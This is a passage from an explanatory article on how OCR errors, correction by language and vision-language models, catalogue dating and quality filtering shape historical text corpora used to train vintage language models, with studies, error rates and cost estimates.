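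The noise Ru and colleagues used was also easy to recognize. To explain its small effect, they offer a proof that relies on the assumption that no stretch of gibberish ever begins like a stretch of clean text. After a few random tokens, a model can identify the text as noise, and its predictions there hardly interfere with its predictions for ordinary prose.

Scanned text breaks that assumption. The words "near the Emerald" may lead to "City" in one scan and to "Cit4" in another. If 5% of the tokens that follow clean text are garbled, even a perfect model has to assign them 5% of its probability, which adds −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits, to the loss on every correct token. A model can reduce this added loss by judging from the preceding page how clean the scan is, but doing so uses some of its capacity.

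Subramanyam and colleagues looked for a general rule. They give a body of text a quality score Q, which can be 1 minus the share of corrupted tokens, and treat corruption as shrinking the data:

effective tokens = D × Q^γ

The exponent γ sets how fast the text loses value as corruption increases. If γ is 1, a corpus with 22% of its tokens corrupted is worth 78% of a clean one. The paper also cites a different result, for data sorted into two classes with some labels flipped at random. If η is the share of flipped labels, the data keeps (1 − 2η)² of its value, which is 31% when 22% of the labels are flipped.

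The closeness to talkie's 30% is a coincidence, since text is not a two-way label and nobody has published the error rate of talkie's raw OCR. Still, the theory allows for anything from a mild loss to a severe one. In experiments, Subramanyam and colleagues added noise at several levels to web text and translation data. The effective amount of data fell more slowly than quality did, so moderate corruption did little harm. If "learning efficiency" means effective data, either real OCR errors were much more harmful than this artificial noise or most of the tokens in talkie's raw text were bad.

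Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) directly challenge Ru and colleagues in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They put random tokens inside clean documents, which is closer to what a scanner does, and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters to see whether training would diverge. Training diverges when the loss climbs and stays high instead of falling. They repeated each set-up 20 times with different random starts. No runs on clean text diverged, but some on noisy text did.

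Zhang and colleagues found that noise drawn from the whole vocabulary, the kind Ru and colleagues had used, was the least harmful. Noise drawn from only five tokens was the most harmful, and it made little difference whether those five were common or rare. Inserting noise between good tokens led to more failures than replacing good tokens with noise. Models with more layers were also more vulnerable. One with 35 layers diverged in 15% of runs when noise made up only 5% of the text.

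Raw OCR partly resembles the harmful kind. Speckled paper tends to produce the same few symbols repeatedly, and the *Oz* page is full of carets inserted between and inside good words. This might help explain why simple pattern rules helped talkie so much, since a rule can easily delete a repeated symbol. But Zhang and colleagues recorded only whether training failed, and a run that finishes normally can still produce a model that has learned less. Talkie and TypewriterLM are both larger than any model in their study, and both completed training on scanned text, so collapse is evidently avoidable when the text is cleaned.

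If a run does fail, a developer can use the study's results to tell whether the cause was noise or an overly high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Both failures inflate the attention logits, the raw scores that decide how much weight each earlier token gets. After 1,000 steps, the highest score was above about 4,000 in the runs that failed because of the learning rate, but only above about 1,800 in those that failed because of noise.

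Evidence from OCR correction supports the view that random noise is a poor substitute for scanning errors. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) describes a model trained on artificial errors to repair OCR output. After training on random errors, the model made real OCR text 7.1% worse, but the same model trained on the same corpus with look-alike characters swapped made it 15.1% better. The experiment shows that a model can learn quite different things from two kinds of noise, though it does not measure how much noise harms pretraining.

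Researchers could settle much of this by taking one set of transcribed books, producing OCR versions at several measured error rates, and training a model on each. They could also train models on text with the same number of random errors, to measure how much of the harm comes from the kinds of errors scanning produces.

### How one error can become false knowledge

A misread letter seldom teaches a model a false fact, because the result is usually not a word. Merged columns can be more misleading, because they join real words into phrases that look like ordinary prose. The best-known possible example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist.

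*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Software that digitized them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research, had already speculated that merged columns produced the phrase, according to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. He had noticed a 1959 paper in which "vegetative" stands directly opposite "electron microscopy". He also suggested that an AI model had picked up the phrase and produced text that a network of fraudulent authors then copied.

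The rival explanation is a mistranslation. The phrase appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, and the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Scanning electron microscopy is a common laboratory technique, so a translator or a translation program could easily have produced the nonsense phrase. A mistranslation explains these early papers better than an AI model does, because they appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Snoswell and colleagues accept both explanations and conclude that two unrelated errors happened to produce the same words.

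Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had absorbed the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did. For one snippet, the 17 most likely completions from GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced it. Based on public information about these models' training data, the team judged that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages.

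The test shows that the models had learned the phrase, but not where they learned it. Common Crawl could have included the faulty scan, the Iranian papers or both, and a model would learn the same words from either. The scanning error is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the false knowledge.

By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers, including one in an Elsevier journal about bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. Elsevier first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", then issued a correction. Each new paper could become training text for later models, and a check for scanning errors would miss the phrase in these papers because they contain no such errors. Deleting every document with the phrase would work for this one case, but Snoswell and colleagues note that it would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

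### Errors in the prompt

Scanning errors can also reach a model after training, when a user gives it an old document and asks about it. The model's parameters no longer change then, so a bad scan affects only that answer. Many studies of OCR noise and language models measure this effect, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about training.

*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs in Question Answering on Multilingual Noisy OCR Data* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) presents MultiOCR-QA, a test of 50,079 questions about historical documents in English, French and German. A language model wrote the questions from corrected text. Six other models answered them twice, once with the corrected passage in the prompt and once with the raw OCR version. The table shows how often one of the six, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, gave an answer containing the expected words.

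| Language | Mean CER | Mean WER | With corrected text | With OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.5% | 30.5% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| French | 5.2% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 43.2% |
| German | 28.2% | 87.1% | 17.7% | 6.2% |

In one English document, a man reports losing the feeling in his leg. The model Gemma 2 answered that "his sense of the leg was gone" when given the corrected text, but that the "fence of his leg is gone" when given the OCR text, in which the long s of "sense" had become an f. Piryani and colleagues compared kinds of error for this model and found that replaced characters, like this one, did the most harm in English and French. Extra characters did moderate harm until there were many of them.

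The scores in the table exaggerate how badly the model misunderstood the documents. If the OCR text contains a misspelled name and the model copies it, the answer counts as wrong. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the same model lost only 6% in English, 1.5% in French and 8% in German. French lost about as much of its score in the table as English, a fifth, with less than half the CER. This is probably because the expected French answers averaged three words and the English ones two, so an error had more chances to fall inside a French answer.

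These models were trained mainly on modern text, and most of them could still answer many questions from poor scans. Their performance is weak evidence of how well they would read if they had been trained on the scans themselves. Training on noisy text may even help a model cope with noisy prompts, according to earlier research cited in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), a study of how models handle scrambled words. A developer who wants a model for reading old scans may therefore have a reason to keep some uncorrected pages in its training text, even if they slow the rest of its learning.

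## Correcting the text and the mistakes correction adds

A curator who finds a scanned text too poor to train on can clean it with pattern rules, have a language model rewrite it, or run newer OCR software on the page images. Rewriting used to cost more than pattern rules, and rerunning OCR used to cost the most. Pattern rules are still by far the cheapest, but having a small vision-language model reread a page can now cost less than having a large language model rewrite its text. Rewriting and rereading also introduce new errors, which are often harder to spot than the ones they remove.

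### Pattern rules

A pattern rule can rejoin words split across lines by finding a letter, a hyphen, a line break and a lower-case letter in sequence, then removing the hyphen and the break. It turns "every-" at the end of one line and "thing" at the start of the next into "everything", but it also turns "well-" and "known" into "wellknown". A curator can prevent many of these mistakes by checking which spelling occurs elsewhere in the book.

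Removing running headers requires a rule that compares the top lines of neighbouring pages and deletes any line that keeps recurring. The rule should allow for small differences, because OCR may misread the same header differently on each page. Even then, it can delete real text, such as a character's name that opens several pages in a row of a printed play.

Such rules run on an ordinary computer and do not need the page images, so most of the work is writing and checking them. In talkie's comparison, rule-based cleaning raised learning efficiency from 30% to 68%. But a rule cannot take the meaning of a sentence into account. OCR software sometimes reads "and" as "arid", and a rule that changed every "arid" to "and" would also change it where "arid" was correct, as in a description of a desert.

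### Correction by a language model

A language model has learned which words tend to occur together, so it can often correct a misread "arid" to "and". The curator cuts the OCR text into segments, prompts the model to correct each one, removes anything the model adds around the corrected text, and rejoins the segments.

Kanerva and colleagues tested seven models in this way on 200 segments from ECCO-TCP and 200 from the Finnish newspapers. Each segment had about 300 tokens. They reported the relative reduction in CER:

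reduction = (CER before − CER after) / CER before

A negative figure means that the text had more errors after correction than before.

| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7.3% | −68.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.5% | −65.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 28.2% | −24.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 35.6% | −19.1% |
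| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |

In English, the best open model would cut ECCO-TCP's character error rate from 7% to roughly 4%, and GPT-4o would cut it to about 3%. In Finnish, which none of the open models officially supports, they all made the text worse. GPT-4o removed a third of the word errors in Finnish, so its result there is a little better than it looks. Still, Kanerva and colleagues concluded that no model was good enough for practical use in Finnish, and that GPT-4o was too expensive to use on whole collections. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better.

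Two studies from 2024 had already disagreed about whether this kind of correction works. One found that language models often made historical text worse, and the other found CER reductions of more than 60%. Differences in procedure may explain part of the disagreement. The largest Llama model regularly added an introduction and a list of its changes. With this extra text left in, its English result was −53.6% instead of 38.7%. Kanerva and colleagues removed the extra text by aligning each output with the OCR text and discarding everything before the first matching character and after the last.

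Segments of 50 or 100 words gave clearly worse corrections than segments of 200 or 300, presumably because they gave the model less context. The start of a segment lacks preceding context at any length. The large Llama model removed 29.1% of the error in the ten words before a segment boundary, but only 9.8% in the ten words after it. Error removal after the boundary rose to about 21% when the prompt also included the preceding segment. Smaller models handled this longer prompt badly and sometimes left out part of the text.

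The model has to generate the whole text again, so the amount of computation depends on the length of the text and hardly at all on the number of errors. The compressed version of the large Llama model needed 43.6 gigabytes of memory, or two graphics processors of the size the team was considering, and removed 38.7% of the error. The uncompressed version needed 132 gigabytes and removed 42.6%.

The method's main limit is that the model works from the OCR text alone, and more computing power cannot overcome this. If the software skipped a column, the model has nothing to restore it from. If a garbled word could be "bath" or "path", the model picks whichever suits the sentence better, even if the page clearly shows the other.

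### Reading the scans again

Rereading works from the page itself, so it can recover text that the old software lost. The FineBooks project is testing whether open models can do this for whole collections of public-domain books. It is a collaboration between Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and the research group EleutherAI. In *FineBooks*, Majstorovic and van Strien describe a comparison of 14 such models on the 2,165 expert-transcribed natural-history pages used for the *BHL OCR Leaderboard*. The best model, dots.mocr, reached 97.6% accuracy, equivalent to a CER of 2.4%.

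That score depends on how the project treats old letters. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* gives each model two error rates. The "diplomatic" rate keeps the long s and counts an ordinary s in its place as an error. The "reading" rate, on which the 97.6% score is based, treats the two letters as the same. Majstorovic and van Strien judge the best models generally good enough to improve large training collections but not for scholarly transcription, because the models often modernize the long s and joined letters. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) similarly argues, from the historians' side, that OCR output meant for training language models is often of little use in the humanities.

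The test pages also leave out most of the difficult material, including newspapers, handwriting, Fraktur and non-Latin scripts, so a curator can learn little from the result about Finnish newspapers or most nineteenth-century German books. Scores on more varied documents are lower. *Churro* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained and tested on 99,491 pages from 155 sets of historical documents. The model scored 82.3% on print and 70.1% on handwriting, but still beat every other vision-language model in the comparison.

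Even the ranking of the models can change from one collection to another. Van Strien's tool *ocr-bench* ranks OCR models on a user's own pages. In its rankings, dots.ocr, the predecessor of dots.mocr, came third of four on a library card catalogue and last of five on the 1771 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. A curator should therefore try several models on a sample of the collection before paying to process all of it.

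For the Boston newspaper project, Cargnelutti and colleagues first had vision-language models reread full pages. The results were promising on simple pages but much worse on dense ones. The researchers cite earlier work on nineteenth-century newspapers in which models given large areas of text repeated themselves endlessly. A Boston page averages about 11,000 tokens, so a model can lose its place at many points. On the Russian books, by contrast, Levchenko found that models generally did best with a whole page at once, because the surrounding text helped them.

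The team therefore cut each newspaper page into items. To train the cutting model, they drew or corrected 47,485 boxes on 1,020 pages. On 153 test pages, the model found 91% of the items, and 93% of its boxes were right. Accuracy may be lower on typical pages, because the test pages averaged about 20 items each, compared with 56 across the whole collection.

Cargnelutti and colleagues then processed every item with both Tesseract and dots.mocr. Tesseract rarely invents whole words, and it records each word's position on the page, which library search systems need. Dots.mocr handles tables, decorative type and damage better. It produced 16.3 billion tokens to Tesseract's 14.7 billion, but its text had fewer distinct words per item (64 against 69), probably because Tesseract's misreadings create spurious words. These figures suggest dots.mocr gives the better text, but the researchers did not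 score either engine against transcribed pages, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Finally, a program put the items back in order by grouping them into columns and reading each column from top to bottom. On 723 hand-checked pages, it gave 81% of the items exactly the right position. It put about 98% of pairs of items in the right relative order, which corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 0.959 (the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order). An article that continues in another column can still end up in separate pieces with an advertisement between them.

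### Two cost estimates

The cost of rereading depends mainly on whether the curator pays for a leading company's model or runs a small open one. Cargnelutti and colleagues assumed a leading model would cost $15 to $50 per million tokens of output. They estimated that running their own pipeline would take about 1,650 hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors, at about $15 an hour.

Harvard's collection has 394 million pages and about 250 billion tokens. Majstorovic and van Strien give a price of between a few cents and a few dollars per thousand pages for open models. That range is wide, so the table uses 10 cents and $3 as examples.

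| Job | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boston newspapers, leading model | 16,300 million tokens × $15 to $50 per million | $244,500 to $815,000 |
| Boston newspapers, own pipeline | 1,650 hours × $15 | $24,750 |
| Harvard books, open model at 10 cents | 394,000 thousand pages × $0.10 | $39,400 |
| Harvard books, open model at $3 | 394,000 thousand pages × $3 | $1.18 million |
| Harvard books, leading model | 250,000 million tokens × $15 to $50 per million | $3.75 million to $12.5 million |

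The Boston figures provide a rough check on the Harvard ones. Dots.mocr took a third of the pipeline's running time, so it accounted for about $8,200 of the cost, or 50 cents per million tokens. At that rate, processing Harvard's books would cost about $125,000, or 32 cents per thousand pages, which is within the FineBooks range. Neither estimate includes the cost of storing and moving hundreds of millions of images or paying people to check the results.

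For a curator with access to the scans, correcting the old text with a large language model is likely to cost more than rereading the pages, and it cannot recover missing text. A language model's computing per token rises roughly in line with its number of parameters, so the 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs over twenty times as much as the 3-billion-parameter dots.mocr. Rereading also requires computing to process the page images, but probably not nearly enough to close that gap. Correction makes more sense when only the text is available, which is common with downloaded collections.

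### The errors that correction adds

Conventional OCR mostly confuses characters with similar shapes. A language model or vision-language model also relies on what it has learned about likely text, so its errors tend to resemble the text it was trained on. Vesalainen and colleagues argue that for historical material, knowing where errors come from matters as much as counting them.

Levchenko's study of Russian books provides the most detailed figures. It tested 11 models on 1,030 pages from 428 books, chosen because no transcription had been online for the models to learn from. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a character error rate of 3.36%, compared with 21.55% for Tesseract. But on letters specific to the period, Gemini's error rate was 9.83%, and the worst model's was 42.23%.

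Levchenko divides many of these errors into two kinds. In one, the "modernization trap", models replaced old spellings with current ones. For example, Russia's spelling reform of 1918 abolished the letter ѣ, and models often wrote the modern е instead. They did even worse with ї, which printers were already giving up during the eighteenth century. The best model on this letter, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preserved it in 30.3% of cases, and two others did so in only 2.1%. Levchenko's explanation is that publishers reprinted older Russian literature in the new spelling after 1918, so models were rarely trained on the original.

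Some models also introduced the opposite distortion, "over-historicization", by inserting medieval letters that Peter the Great's reform had removed by 1710, decades before these books were printed. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this about once per document, while Claude 3.7 never did. Modernization was much more common. Documents from the 1750s to the 1770s contain about eight ї's on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would lose between five and six of them at its overall rate of loss.

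A prompt in Russian that described the period helped the models keep genuine old letters. The number of false archaic letters also fell, from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but that drop could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Levchenko concludes that the models treat everything old as one period, and that they cannot learn better unless their training text carries dates. The error patterns support the first point. The second is a conjecture, since Levchenko could not inspect the models' training data. Levchenko's own small model, trained on this kind of print, had about half the CER of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so suitable examples evidently solve much of the problem. (That comparison may slightly favour the small model, because people made the ground truth by correcting its output.)

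Modernization also affects English and Finnish texts, but scoring rules can hide it. Kanerva and colleagues converted the long s and the old Finnish w to their modern equivalents before scoring, and found that GPT-4o reduced errors by 58.1% in English and 11.9% in Finnish. Without that conversion, it would have reduced errors by 34.9% in English and increased them by 10.1% in Finnish.

Changing every "ſome" to "some" is harmless and probably useful when training a general-purpose model, since it puts all the examples of the word under one spelling. But it also erases the original spelling, which matters to a historian of the language or a curator training a vintage model.

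Invented text is harmful in any training set. A vision-language model writes whatever is most probable given the image and the words it has already produced. On a blank or nearly blank page, the image offers little guidance, so the model relies more on patterns learned in training and may write a plausible paragraph that nobody printed. In the Boston figures, dots.mocr returned text for about 1.9 million items, 2.2% of the total, in which Tesseract found none. Many are probably decorative headings that Tesseract could not read, but some could be pictures or smudges for which dots.mocr made up words.

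Endless repetition arises in a similar way. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, the most probable continuation is often the same phrase again, and the model repeats it until it reaches its length limit. A few such pages can distort an average. If 99 pages have a CER of 2% and the model adds text nine times the length of the original to one more, that page has a CER of at least 900% and the mean for all 100 rises to about 11%. The median stays at 2%, so a curator should look at it as well. Cargnelutti and colleagues removed loops with pattern rules, which works well because loops are easy to detect. A careless rule could delete real text, though, because nineteenth-century advertisers sometimes printed the same line many times for emphasis.

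A model could also write modern facts into an old page. Suppose a newspaper from 1905 mentions the "forty-five states" and a fold in the paper hides the number. A model trained on recent text might fill the gap with "fifty", which would put a fact from more than half a century later into a vintage model's training data. The studies discussed here measured letters and words but did not count errors of this kind, so their results do not show how common they are. The risk should be highest where the page is least legible, because the model has the least evidence of what was printed.

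### Why a fluent error can do more harm than garbage

Garbled text is easy to find because it lowers the dictionary score, uses extra tokens and raises bits per byte (BPB). A fluent misreading, such as "merely enforced" for "rigorously enforced", passes these checks. It can even have a lower BPB than the correct text, because a correcting model tends to replace unusual words with predictable ones. A curator who compares scores before and after correction may therefore mistake lost information for better quality.

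Fluent errors also tend to be the same from one text to the next. Suppose that 100 articles name the builder of a bridge as Hallum, and that OCR garbles the name in 60 of them, producing versions such as "Hal1um", "Ilallum" and "Hallnm", most of which occur once or twice. A model trained on the articles would probably still learn the right name, because "Hallum" appears 40 times, far more than any other version. If a correcting model changes all 60 garbled names to the more common surname Hallam, the text looks cleaner, but the wrong name now outnumbers the right one by 60 to 40, and a model trained on the text would probably learn the wrong name.

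Uncorrected text is still not better in general. A model can reliably correct the common words that make up most of a book, and the talkie comparison suggests that leaving OCR errors in place does a lot of harm. Correction is riskiest for names, numbers, dates and rare words, where the context does not determine the right reading and a model's predictions are unreliable.

A curator can limit the damage by keeping the old OCR text next to the new version and comparing them. The Boston dataset makes this possible by including both engines' output for every item. Someone should check the image if dots.mocr gives a name or date and Tesseract has nothing like it in the same place, or if dots.mocr found a paragraph in an item where Tesseract found no text. The comparison will miss words that both engines misread in the same way, and on badly damaged pages it will flag more words than anyone can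 check. For those pages, it may be safer to mark the gaps than to let a model fill them.

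## Finding out which years the text comes from

Even when a text has been perfectly corrected, a curator needs its date to keep later text out of a vintage model and to measure a collection's era skew, which is the over- or under-representation of particular periods. The dates of scanned books come almost entirely from library catalogues, and cataloguers recorded them to help readers find books, not to establish when the text was written.

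### Dating books from catalogue records

Most large libraries keep their records in a format called MARC 21. Each record has a one-letter code for the type of date, followed by two four-character dates, Date 1 and Date 2. For an ordinary book, Date 1 is the year of publication and Date 2 is blank.

Cargnelutti and colleagues used Date 1 for Harvard's books where they could, and Date 2 otherwise. They rejected dates that were empty, that read 9999, or that contained a letter, such as "18uu" for an unknown year in the nineteenth century. They also rejected every record whose code marked a periodical or other continuing publication, and every record for which the cataloguer had not tried to enter a date. Of 1,075,899 records, 729,604 passed:

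| Period | Dated records | Share of dated records |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1820 | 31,680 | 4.3% |
| 1820–1879 | 257,101 | 35.2% |
| 1880–1919 | 393,878 | 54.0% |
| 1920–1929 | 22,601 | 3.1% |
| 1930 and later | 24,344 | 3.3% |

The team reports that 61% of the collection dates from 1820 to 1920 and 37% from 1880 to 1910. These are shares of all records, including those without a usable date. Among dated records alone, the shares are 89% and 54%. (The ranges are sums of whole decades, so both of them actually end in 1919.)

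The true share for 1820–1919 could be anywhere from 61%, if none of the undated third of volumes came from those years, to 93%, if all of them did. It is probably towards the upper end, because Harvard is unlikely to have collected its periodicals from entirely different years than its books. But the undated volumes could still shift the balance between decades.

A curator can recover some of the missing dates. The released dataset keeps the original date fields, so "18uu" places a volume in a century and "189u" in a decade. The scanned text also includes the title page, which usually gives the year. A curator should look for it before cleaning the text, because cleaning often removes title pages.

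MARC 21 has a separate code for reprints, with the year of the reprint in Date 1 and the year of the original in Date 2. Under the Harvard rule, an 1895 reprint of a novel from 1813 therefore counts as a book from 1895. That year works for preventing leakage, because nothing in the volume can be later than 1895. A curator who also wants to know which period's language and opinions a model is learning needs the 1813 date as well.

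Reprints are fairly common. Cargnelutti and colleagues found 41,366 volumes, or 3.8% of the collection, that nearly duplicate another volume, including editions with almost identical text. The real number of reprints must be higher, since this method cannot detect a reprint if Harvard's collection lacks the earlier edition. When it finds a match, the earliest date in the group is a better estimate of when someone wrote the text.

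**Periodicals and sets.** A periodical's record usually covers the whole run, so its first date is the year the periodical began, even for later volumes. If a periodical began in 1882, a curator who relies on that date will assign its 1925 volume to 1882. Dropping periodicals, as Cargnelutti and colleagues did for their count, avoids this error but loses journals, annual reports and much else. Sets of books that took decades to complete have the same dating problem, and the Harvard rule does not exclude them.

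Some books in Harvard's data may be listed under the wrong date. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found unusually low bits per byte (BPB) for books from the 1660s. They traced this to 58 volumes of *Acts and Resolves passed by the General Court*, which they describe as the legislative record of colonial Massachusetts, with clean OCR and formulaic prose. But a small colony is unlikely to have printed 58 volumes of laws in ten years. Much later printings, catalogued under the first year the series covers, would explain both the number of volumes and the clean OCR. Checking the title pages would settle the question. A score that is very unusual for a book's listed date is a good reason to check that date.

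### How the collections compare

The cutoff year of a vintage model is only the latest date in its training text and can be far from the average. Half of Harvard's dated volumes come from before about 1888, a date estimated by interpolating within the 1880s. A model trained on the volumes from before 1931 would have a cutoff of 1930, but its typical book would be more than 40 years older, and only about 3% of its books would come from the 1920s. Talkie's training text also includes newspapers, patents and other material, so its balance may differ.

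TypewriterLM's corpus has a similar distribution. Luo and colleagues chart its tokens by decade and describe it as concentrated between 1800 and 1900. Harvard's books make up nearly all of it, so the dates of Harvard's volumes allow a rough estimate. Assuming 40% of the volumes from the 1910s date from 1910–1913, about 2% of the dated volumes in the corpus's range come from the eighteenth century, 73% from the nineteenth and 25% from 1900–1913, with a median year of about 1884. These figures count volumes in all languages, while TypewriterLM's corpus includes only English text and excludes books with poor OCR, so its real distribution will be somewhat different.

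Newspapers are much easier to date, because every issue is dated. The Boston dataset covers 1795 to 1930 and has metadata for each issue, so a user can count its text by decade or by month. Cargnelutti and colleagues chart the dataset's tokens by decade but do not give the counts.

The Boston newspapers can narrow the gap that Harvard's books leave in the 1920s, but probably can't close it. If Harvard's dated books from the 1920s are as long as the collection's average volume, about 231,000 tokens, they hold about 5 billion tokens in all languages. The newspapers hold 16.3 billion tokens across 136 years, an average of 1.2 billion per decade. Even if they held three times that average for the 1920s, the two sources together would supply less than 9 billion tokens for the decade, compared with about 30 billion in Harvard's dated books from the 1900s alone.

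A much larger newspaper collection, the Library of Congress's Chronicling America, has around 20 million page scans. *American Stories* (2023), which describes a dataset built from these scans, notes that they are concentrated before 1925 because papers from those years are in the public domain.

### Why so much of the text comes from the same decades

The number of dated Harvard volumes rises every decade, from 24,633 in the 1820s to 131,338 in the 1900s. Printing grew greatly over this period, as steam presses and wood-pulp paper made books cheaper and schooling created more readers. Libraries also grew, and they bought mostly new books. Harvard's counts combine the two effects. To separate them, a curator would need to compare the library's holdings with a count of all the titles published in each decade, such as one from a national bibliography.

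The fall after 1910 has a different cause, at least in part. When Google began scanning Harvard's books in 2006, US copyright had expired only on works published before 1923. If scanning had stopped at that boundary, the dataset would cover only three years of the 1920s, and that decade would have about 30% as many volumes as the 1910s. The actual figure is 34%, so the gap in the 1920s seems to reflect copyright law at the time of scanning. Copyright has since expired on books from 1923 to 1930, but they will not appear in the dataset until somebody scans them.

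This does not explain why the number of volumes had already halved between the 1900s and the 1910s, since books from both decades were out of copyright in the US by 2006. About half of Harvard's books are in languages other than English, so the drop may have happened because the First World War disrupted European publishing and shipping. Google or Harvard may also have been more cautious about foreign books whose authors had died recently, but both explanations are guesses.

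Some of the skew is within periods, so counting volumes by decade does not reveal it. Harvard bought books for scholars, and Cargnelutti and colleagues found that literature, law, philosophy, religion and science are especially well represented. The most common subject heading is for law reports and digests, with 13,906 volumes. A library also tends to keep one copy of each book, however many the publisher sold, so its collection reflects what people published more than what they read. A sermon that 200 people read can therefore count for as much in training as a novel that sold 200,000 copies, or for more if the sermon is longer.

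Many people had little chance to publish. Several American slave states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read or write, so most of what these collections contain about slavery comes from free people, and much of it from people who defended slavery. The poor, most women for much of the period, and people under colonial rule faced similar limits. European officials and missionaries often wrote about colonized people in their place. A curator can give more weight to the surviving writing from these groups, but cannot add what they were prevented from writing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their corpus centres on the United States and Britain and does not represent records from other English-speaking regions.

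Newspapers reached more people, but they are also a selective record. In Britain, a tax on each copy kept legal newspapers expensive until 1855, so those from before that year were written mainly for readers who could afford them. Digitization narrows the selection further. Boston Public Library holds tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitized about three million, of which 1.47 million are in the dataset. Assuming the library holds at least 20 million pages, it has digitized at most about 15% of them and released at most about 7% as training text. Libraries generally prefer long, complete runs on good film, so they are less likely to choose a short-lived paper from a union or a Black community with half its issues missing.

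The Boston dataset covers towns across Massachusetts and includes some of the immigrant press. Of its items, 97.6% are in English, 1.2% in Yiddish, 0.6% in German and 0.5% in Swedish. About a third of its tokens come from advertisements. A model trained on it would learn a good deal about the price of goods in Boston, but much less about how people in Georgia or Bengal saw the events it covers.

### Quality filters that remove old text

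Cleaning can unintentionally change the age of a collection. In Lowry-Duda and colleagues' BPB scores for Harvard's books, the median is about 2.5 for volumes from the seventeenth century, 1.4 for those from the middle of the nineteenth and 1.0 for those from the middle of the twentieth. A developer who discards high-scoring text as noise will therefore discard old text more often than recent text.

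The size of the effect depends on the cutoff. Suppose a curator removes the worst-scoring quarter of all paragraphs, which means everything above 2.03. In at least half of the seventeenth-century volumes, more than half the paragraphs would go, because the volume's median is already above the cutoff. A fuller estimate needs an assumption about how scores vary within a period. If their logarithms follow a bell curve, the share removed is

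share removed = 1 − Φ((ln 2.03 − ln m) / σ)

Here m is the period's median score, σ is the spread of the logarithms, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The quartiles of the whole collection, 1.18 and 2.03, imply a σ of about 0.40. The last column of the table shows the result of cutting the top and bottom tenth of each volume, the rule used for Harvard's plain-text version.

| Period | Median BPB | Removed by a fixed cutoff of 2.03 | Removed by the rule within each volume |
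|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 2.5 | about 70% | 20% |
| Mid-19th century | 1.4 | about 18% | 20% |
| Mid-20th century | 1.0 | about 4% | 20% |

These estimates are rough, but the difference between periods is too large to depend much on the exact spread. The fixed cutoff is about 17 times as likely to remove a paragraph from the seventeenth century as one from the mid-twentieth. The rule applied within each volume leaves the balance between periods almost unchanged. However, it also keeps four-fifths of a book that is garbled throughout, so it needs a second rule for whole volumes. One option is to compare each volume with others from the same decade and language and remove the worst few per cent.

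How much good text a fixed cutoff would discard depends on why old books score higher. Some of the difference comes from OCR errors, which are more common with older paper and type. Some comes from old spelling and vocabulary, to which a modern model assigns lower probability even in a perfect transcription. The model may also have been trained on more books from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than from earlier ones. Lowry-Duda and colleagues point out that OCR confidence is fairly steady across their English books while the scores still fall over time, which suggests that noise is not the whole explanation. They also warn that the few available books from after 1930 are an unusual sample, so the last part of the decline may be misleading. Proofread books from each century would provide a better test, since scanning errors could not explain any decline that remained.

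Other filters have similar effects. Luo and colleagues kept only Harvard books that scored above 92 on two measures of OCR quality, presumably the Google and OCRoscope scores supplied with the dataset. Both average about 88, so the rule is strict, and the 10-point gap between them for the eighteenth and twentieth centuries makes it stricter still. The higher average cannot exceed 100, so the lower one cannot exceed about 90, and an average volume from either century would fail. The rule has probably made TypewriterLM's corpus more heavily nineteenth-century than the library it came from. (The averages cover all languages, so the effect on English books may be smaller.)

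Language filters can also make mistakes. Automatic detection labelled 1.8 billion tokens of Harvard's collection as Scots and 539 million as Nigerian Pidgin. Hardly anyone printed books in Nigerian Pidgin in this period, so most of the text labelled as Pidgin must be something else, probably English with old spelling, dialect or OCR errors. A pipeline that kept only text labelled as English would lose this material, which is equal to about 2% of the collection's English but is unlikely to be a random sample of it.

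Removing duplicates can also change which year a paragraph appears to come from. When a paragraph appears in several books, the plain-text version of Harvard's collection keeps the copy from the volume whose barcode comes first in alphabetical order. If that volume is a 1920 edition, a curator who takes the plain text and discards everything after 1913 will lose the paragraph, even if an 1880 edition also contains it. It is safer to select by date first and then remove duplicates, which the annotated version of the dataset allows.

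A curator can detect all these effects by counting the tokens from each decade before and after every cleaning step. A step that removes 5% of the collection but half of its eighteenth-century text is filtering by age, even if nobody intended it to.

### Text from after the cutoff

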